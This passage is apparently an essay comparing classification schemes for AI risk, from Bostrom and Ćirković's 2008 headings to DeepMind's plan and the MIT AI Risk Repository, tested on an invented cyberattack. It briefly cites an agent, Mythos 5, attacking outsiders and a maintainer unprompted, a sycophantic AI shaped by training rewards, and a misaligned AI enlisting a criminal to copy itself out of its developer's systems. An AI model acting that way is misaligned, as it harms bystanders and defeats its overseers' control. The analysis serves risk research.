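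Rohin Shah, also an AI safety researcher, replied that Krueger's complaint applied instead to the word "structural", which suggests that no particular person or organisation did anything wrong. People call the crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft accidents, he wrote, and still blame Boeing. Krueger admitted that this was a good point, but answered that people who think only about accidents may expect developers to solve the problem by being more careful, and may overlook the incentives that push developers to be less careful.

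Both concerns are reasonable. In the Uber crash, the engineers who switched off the brake were to blame, and the pressure on them also made such a decision more likely. An investigator who considered only one of these facts would miss a way to prevent another crash.

The book's phrase "unintended consequences" avoids part of this dispute because it also covers harms that people could have seen coming, such as climate change. When Bensinger defended the distinction, Krueger replied that "unintentional" would probably be a better word than "accident" in most cases, but also asked whether "intend" meant seeking an outcome or merely being able to predict it. A developer who knowingly accepts a 10% chance of disaster to beat a rival does not seek the disaster, so the 2008 heading would still cover it, along with disasters that nobody foresaw.

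## How later classifications divide the risks of AI

In 2008 Bostrom and Ćirković had to give AI a single place on a list of thirteen risks. Researchers who write only about AI can divide its risks into categories, and by March 2026 one survey had collected 74 documents that do so. The best-known schemes still depend heavily on whether someone intended harm. They differ over whose intentions count and how to classify harm that someone foresaw but did not want.

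### Cause and timing

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, made what he believed was the first systematic classification of the ways an AI could become dangerous. It has four causes. People can make an AI dangerous on purpose or by mistake, something in its surroundings can make it dangerous, or the AI can change itself. Each of these can happen before or after people start using the system, which gives eight pathways.

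For example, a programmer or even a janitor might sabotage an AI before its release. After release, a hacker might reverse one sign in the formula for its goal, so that a system built to cure cancer tries to cause as many cases as possible. The pathways that start in an AI's surroundings are more far-fetched. They include a cosmic ray that flips the one bit keeping an AI friendly, and an AI program that astronomers extract from an alien signal.

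Yampolskiy reversed the 2008 chapter's emphasis. He thought the most important problem was an AI that somebody makes malevolent on purpose. Sceptics cannot dismiss the danger of an AI built to do harm by saying that a design mistake may never happen. A malicious designer can also deliberately include every fault that other designers introduce by accident. But these arguments concern how bad a malevolent AI could be more than how likely anyone is to build one.

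Well-meaning builders are hard to place in Yampolskiy's table. Under "by mistake", he lists an AI that the Islamic State correctly builds to enforce Sharia law and one that the West correctly builds to enforce liberal democracy, because each side might consider the other's AI malevolent. Neither builder has made a mistake in the ordinary sense. Yudkowsky's programmer who builds an AI to install communism is similarly hard to place under the 2008 headings. Yampolskiy conceded that most of the problems he described could go in several categories, and said he had put each where it was most likely to occur.

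### What the creators expected

Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, AI researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, objected in "Taxonomy and Analysis of Societal-Scale Risks from AI" (*TASRA*, 2023) that Yampolskiy's table assumes an AI's creators share one intention. Several companies may build systems for different purposes, and the harm may come from how those systems interact. Critch and Russell therefore began by asking who was accountable. They borrowed safety engineers' method of tracing possible failures through a tree of questions. The table lists their questions in order, and the first "no" determines the type of risk.

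| Question | Type of risk if the answer is no |
|---|---|
| Is one group mainly accountable for creating the AI? | 1. Diffusion of responsibility |
| Did its creators expect a major impact on society? | 2. Bigger than expected |
| Did they expect a substantial risk to society? | 3. Worse than expected |
| Did they intend the AI to harm anyone? | 4. Wilful indifference |
| Were they acting for a state? | 5. Criminal weaponisation (if yes, 6. State weaponisation) |

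Critch and Russell use the "flash crash" of 2010 as their example of diffuse responsibility. Trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the American stock market within minutes, though people reversed the damage. A bigger-than-expected harm might occur if a company generates hate speech to test its filters and accidentally leaks the collection. For a worse-than-expected harm, they imagine an email assistant that learns to make people nervous about offending one another, because nervous users accept more of its suggestions.

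Wilful indifference covers a company that keeps a profitable product unchanged even though its own staff worry that it harms users. The 2008 editors had no separate category for this, because their "unintended consequences" include both foreseen and unforeseen harm. The teams in the 2013 race model would belong under wilful indifference.

Every question has only two answers, so the tree covers every case. Critch and Russell did not think this was enough to make it useful, because one could also sort all disasters by whether the day of the month is a prime number and learn nothing. They thought a classification was useful only if it revealed new risks or suggested helpful remedies.

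Their focus on creators gives odd results when someone else misuses an AI. The spies who used Claude in 2025 meant harm, but Anthropic, which created Claude, did not, so anyone who answered the questions literally would not class the case as either kind of weaponisation. Critch and Russell evidently wanted to include such cases, since they discuss delivery drones that criminals convert to carry explosives.

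*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) criticizes TASRA for having no variable for whether humans helped to cause the catastrophe, or how many did. TASRA would classify an agent that attacked outsiders without instructions, as Mythos 5 did in the British test, by what its creators expected. In this respect it resembles the 2008 book, in which only human intentions count.

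### Four sources of catastrophe

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside of the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, wrote *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) for a wide audience. It draws on Yampolskiy's causes but uses only four categories. The first, malicious use, is intentional. The second, an AI race, is structural, because competition pushes people to deploy unsafe systems even though this benefits nobody. The third, organisational risks, covers accidents that arise from the complexity of AI and of the organisations developing it. The fourth, rogue AIs, concerns the difficulty of controlling a technology more intelligent than we are.

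The race, the accidents and the rogue AIs would all fit under "unintended consequences" in the 2008 book. Yudkowsky's chapter is mainly about rogue AIs.

Hendrycks and colleagues put cyberwarfare and autonomous weapons under the AI race, even though military attacks are intentional. Yampolskiy had put cyber weapons under "on purpose". He classified weapons by what they are for, while Hendrycks and colleagues classified them by why countries feel they have to build them. Both approaches are reasonable, and they point to different people who might prevent the weapons' use.

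The four sources can also lead to one another. In one of the paper's examples, competition makes a company spend less on security, its AI leaks, and a malicious person uses it to do harm. The race, the company and the attacker would each be partly responsible.

### Who the adversary is

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) sets out Google DeepMind's plan for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined there as AI that matches highly skilled people at a wide range of mental tasks. The people who worked on the paper include Rohin Shah, who had argued with Krueger over the word "accident", and Allan Dafoe, who helped to introduce the idea of structural risk.

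"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" (2025) distinguishes four areas of risk by who, if anyone, is the adversary. In misuse, the adversary is the user, who tells an AI to do harm against its developer's wishes. In misalignment, it is the AI, which knowingly causes harm that its developer did not want. Mistakes involve no adversary, as when an AI running a power grid might overload a line because it did not know that the line needed maintenance. In structural risk, no single actor is at fault.

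"Knowingly" has an unusually broad meaning here. Shah and colleagues count harm as misalignment if the reason for it lies in the AI or its training and the designers would not endorse that reason. An AI that jokes about death to a user at a funeral has made a mistake if nobody told it about the funeral. An AI that agrees with whatever its users believe, because people rewarded it for agreeing during training, is misaligned even if it cannot explain what it is doing. The definition does not depend on whether the AI has beliefs. Mythos 5's attack on the open-source maintainer very probably meets it, because Mythos 5 kept attacking in replays that supplied the missing facts.

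The definition of misuse covers only users who go against the developer's wishes, so it leaves out a company leader who uses the company's own AI to stage a coup.

### Malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) divides the risks of AI into three categories. More than 100 experts contributed to it, including nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations, so its classification is probably the closest to an official international one.

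Malicious use includes crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and help with biological or chemical weapons. Malfunctions include everyday unreliability, such as made-up information, and loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people have no clear way to regain it. Systemic risks come from the widespread use of AI. Among these, Bengio and colleagues discuss lost jobs and threats to people's ability to make informed choices and act on them.

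The catastrophe Yudkowsky described therefore shares a category with a chatbot's factual errors, because in both cases an AI fails to do what people wanted, though the two differ enormously in scale. Bengio and colleagues don't give competition between developers its own section among the risks, but they mention the pressure to put speed before safety as one reason all the risks are hard to manage.

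### Counting intentional and unintentional risks

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of risks drawn from other people's classifications. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) introduced it, and the March 2026 version contains 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Slattery and colleagues adapted Yampolskiy's scheme to label each risk by cause, recording whether a human or an AI causes it, whether it is intentional, and whether it occurs before or after deployment. Unlike the 2008 editors, they allow an AI's action to be intentional. They also label risks by the kind of harm, using seven domains and 24 subdomains.

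The documents contained enough information for Slattery and colleagues to label 1,480 of the risks by cause. They attributed 42% of these risks to AI systems and 38% to humans. They classed 35% as intentional and 35% as unintentional, and for most of the others the documents did not clearly state the intention.

The equal shares suggest that people who list the risks of AI do not see the subject as mainly about either attacks or accidents. The repository does not record probability or severity, so the equal shares do not mean that attacks and accidents are equally likely or harmful. The repository also includes plagiarism as well as pandemics, so its totals are a poor guide to global catastrophes in particular.

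The shares also depend on how finely each author divides a subject. A list of ten types of fraud adds ten intentional risks, while a single entry on human extinction adds one. According to the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025), nine new documents added about 200 risks, so a few long lists could shift the percentages. Slattery and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not tested whether people outside their team would assign the same labels.

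Slattery and colleagues define "intentional" differently from the 2008 editors. They call a risk intentional if it is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and unintentional if it is unexpected. By this definition, climate change, which the 2008 book classed as an unintended consequence, could count as intentional, because scientists have long expected that burning coal for electricity would warm the climate. If the researchers had used the book's meaning, the shares of intentional and unintentional risks might not have been equal.

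### One cyberattack under seven schemes

Suppose a government learns that a rival will soon have an AI agent that can break into military networks. It tells its own cyber agency to release a similar agent, which the agency built, months early and without the usual tests. The agency aims it at the rival's supply depots. The agent disables them, but then, contrary to what anyone in the government wanted, it spreads through shipping companies' computers and shuts down ports and hospitals in uninvolved countries.

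The table shows where the attack, its spread and the rushed release would go under the 2008 headings and the six later schemes.

| Scheme | Attack on the rival | Spread to other countries | Rushed release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom and Ćirković | Hostile act | Unintended consequence, if separated from the attack | No separate heading |
| Yampolskiy | On purpose, before deployment | By mistake, before or after deployment | No separate category |
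| Critch and Russell | State weaponisation, if the agency expected a major impact | Bigger than expected, if it did not | No separate type |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | AI race | Organisational risk or rogue AI | AI race |
| Shah and colleagues | No area, because the developer wanted it | Misalignment or mistake | Structural risk |
| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use | Malfunction | A difficulty in managing risks |
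| Slattery and colleagues | Human, intentional | AI, unintentional | Competitive dynamics |

Critch and Russell's entry depends on the order of their questions. They ask whether the creators expected a major impact on society before asking whether they intended harm. If the agency expected only to disable a few depots, they class the case as "bigger than expected" without considering the government's hostile intention. If it expected a major impact, the attack and the spread both count as state weaponisation.

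Investigators would need a fact that might take months to find before they could choose between Shah and colleagues' labels for the spread. If training had rewarded the agent for disabling as many machines as possible, the agent was misaligned. If the agency had given it an outdated list of military addresses, the spread was a mistake. If the agency had taken a company's model and used it against the company's wishes, the attack itself would be misuse.

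The later schemes improve on the 2008 headings most clearly in how they treat the rushed release. Three of them have a category for competition, which points to something the government could have done differently before anyone wrote the code. Under the 2008 headings, the book's editors could only have mentioned the rush as background to a hostile act.

### What a label changes in practice

The countries that lost their ports will probably consider sanctions or retaliation if they call the spread an attack, but are more likely to send for engineers and ask for compensation if they call it a malfunction. A government that blamed the race would want arms-control negotiators. Direct evidence that the label matters is scarce, though it seems obvious that it does.

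Google DeepMind's plan is some evidence that different labels go with different remedies. Shah and colleagues want to prevent misuse by keeping dangerous abilities away from bad actors, which involves guarding the model against theft, restricting who can use it and watching for attacks. They want to address misalignment through better supervision during training, backed by security measures that treat the AI as an untrusted insider.

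Shah and colleagues left the other two areas out of the plan. They expected ordinary safety engineering to make severe harm from mistakes unlikely, and they thought structural risks often needed new norms or institutions that a developer could not easily provide. In the invented case, their plan would therefore address the misaligned agent but not the rush to release it. However, they had grouped the risks by remedy, so their view of the remedies influenced the labels at least as much as the reverse.

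Other researchers also match remedies to categories. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend legal liability for developers to counter malicious use, international coordination to counter an AI race, audits to counter organisational failures and technical research to counter rogue AIs. Where responsibility is diffuse, Critch and Russell want regulators to oversee algorithms much as they oversee food and medicines. Slattery and colleagues suggest training requirements for risks that come from human decisions and technical standards for those that come from AI. These recommendations do not show that any government has chosen a remedy because of how a risk was classified.

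There is even less evidence about which experts get involved. Computer-security specialists helped write the 2018 report on malicious use. Treating misuse as a separate subject may have attracted them, or their interest may have helped make it one. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, uses the MIT labels as one way to sort incidents. That helps researchers find similar cases but doesn't show that anyone responds to them differently.

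The effect on responsibility is easier to see, because in law a label can decide who pays. Like the invented attack, the NotPetya worm of 2017 spread far beyond its apparent target. The drug company Merck claimed about $1.4 billion from its insurers, who refused to pay because their policies excluded losses from "hostile or warlike action". Courts in New Jersey ruled for Merck in 2022 and 2023, finding that the exclusion did not cover this kind of cyberattack, and the two sides settled in 2024. The judges based their rulings on the contract and did not choose between theories of risk.

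Lawmakers, however, don't always classify AI risks by intention. Bengio and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" for the danger of large-scale harm from general-purpose AI models. A biological attack carried out with AI's help could therefore be a systemic risk under the Act and malicious use in Bengio and colleagues' scheme. The Act gives developers of models that pose systemic risk extra duties, whether the harm would come from an attack or an accident.

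### Whether it matters that every scheme leaks

None of the seven schemes has a single category for the whole cyberattack, which could be a reason to doubt that such categories are worth having. Shah and colleagues use theirs while describing their four areas as neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. They give the example of a misaligned AI that gets a criminal to help it copy itself out of the developer's computers. In that case, they would use the precautions for both misuse and misalignment.

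*Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Distributed Ledger Technology* (2019) treats overlap between lists of dangers as an advantage, because if we look for ways to block every danger on several lists, a precaution we miss under one heading may turn up under another. This is a good reply as long as the aim is to think of precautions. A cyber agency that went through the whole table would consider testing its agent, limiting where it could go and seeking an agreement with its rival, whichever labels it preferred.

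Overlapping labels are less helpful when the precautions against each danger conflict. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with people's goals plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, though they think techniques without this drawback are possible in principle. Better control might have kept the cyber agency's agent inside the rival's depots, but it would also have given the agency a more usable weapon. Using both labels would not settle which danger was greater.

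Some people also have to choose a single label. A court has to decide whether an exclusion applies. Slattery and colleagues have to give each risk one label for intention before they can calculate percentages, so they would have to enter the cyberattack and its spread as two risks. The editors of a book can split a subject in the same way, as Bostrom and Ćirković did with disease, but only if they have two chapters on it.
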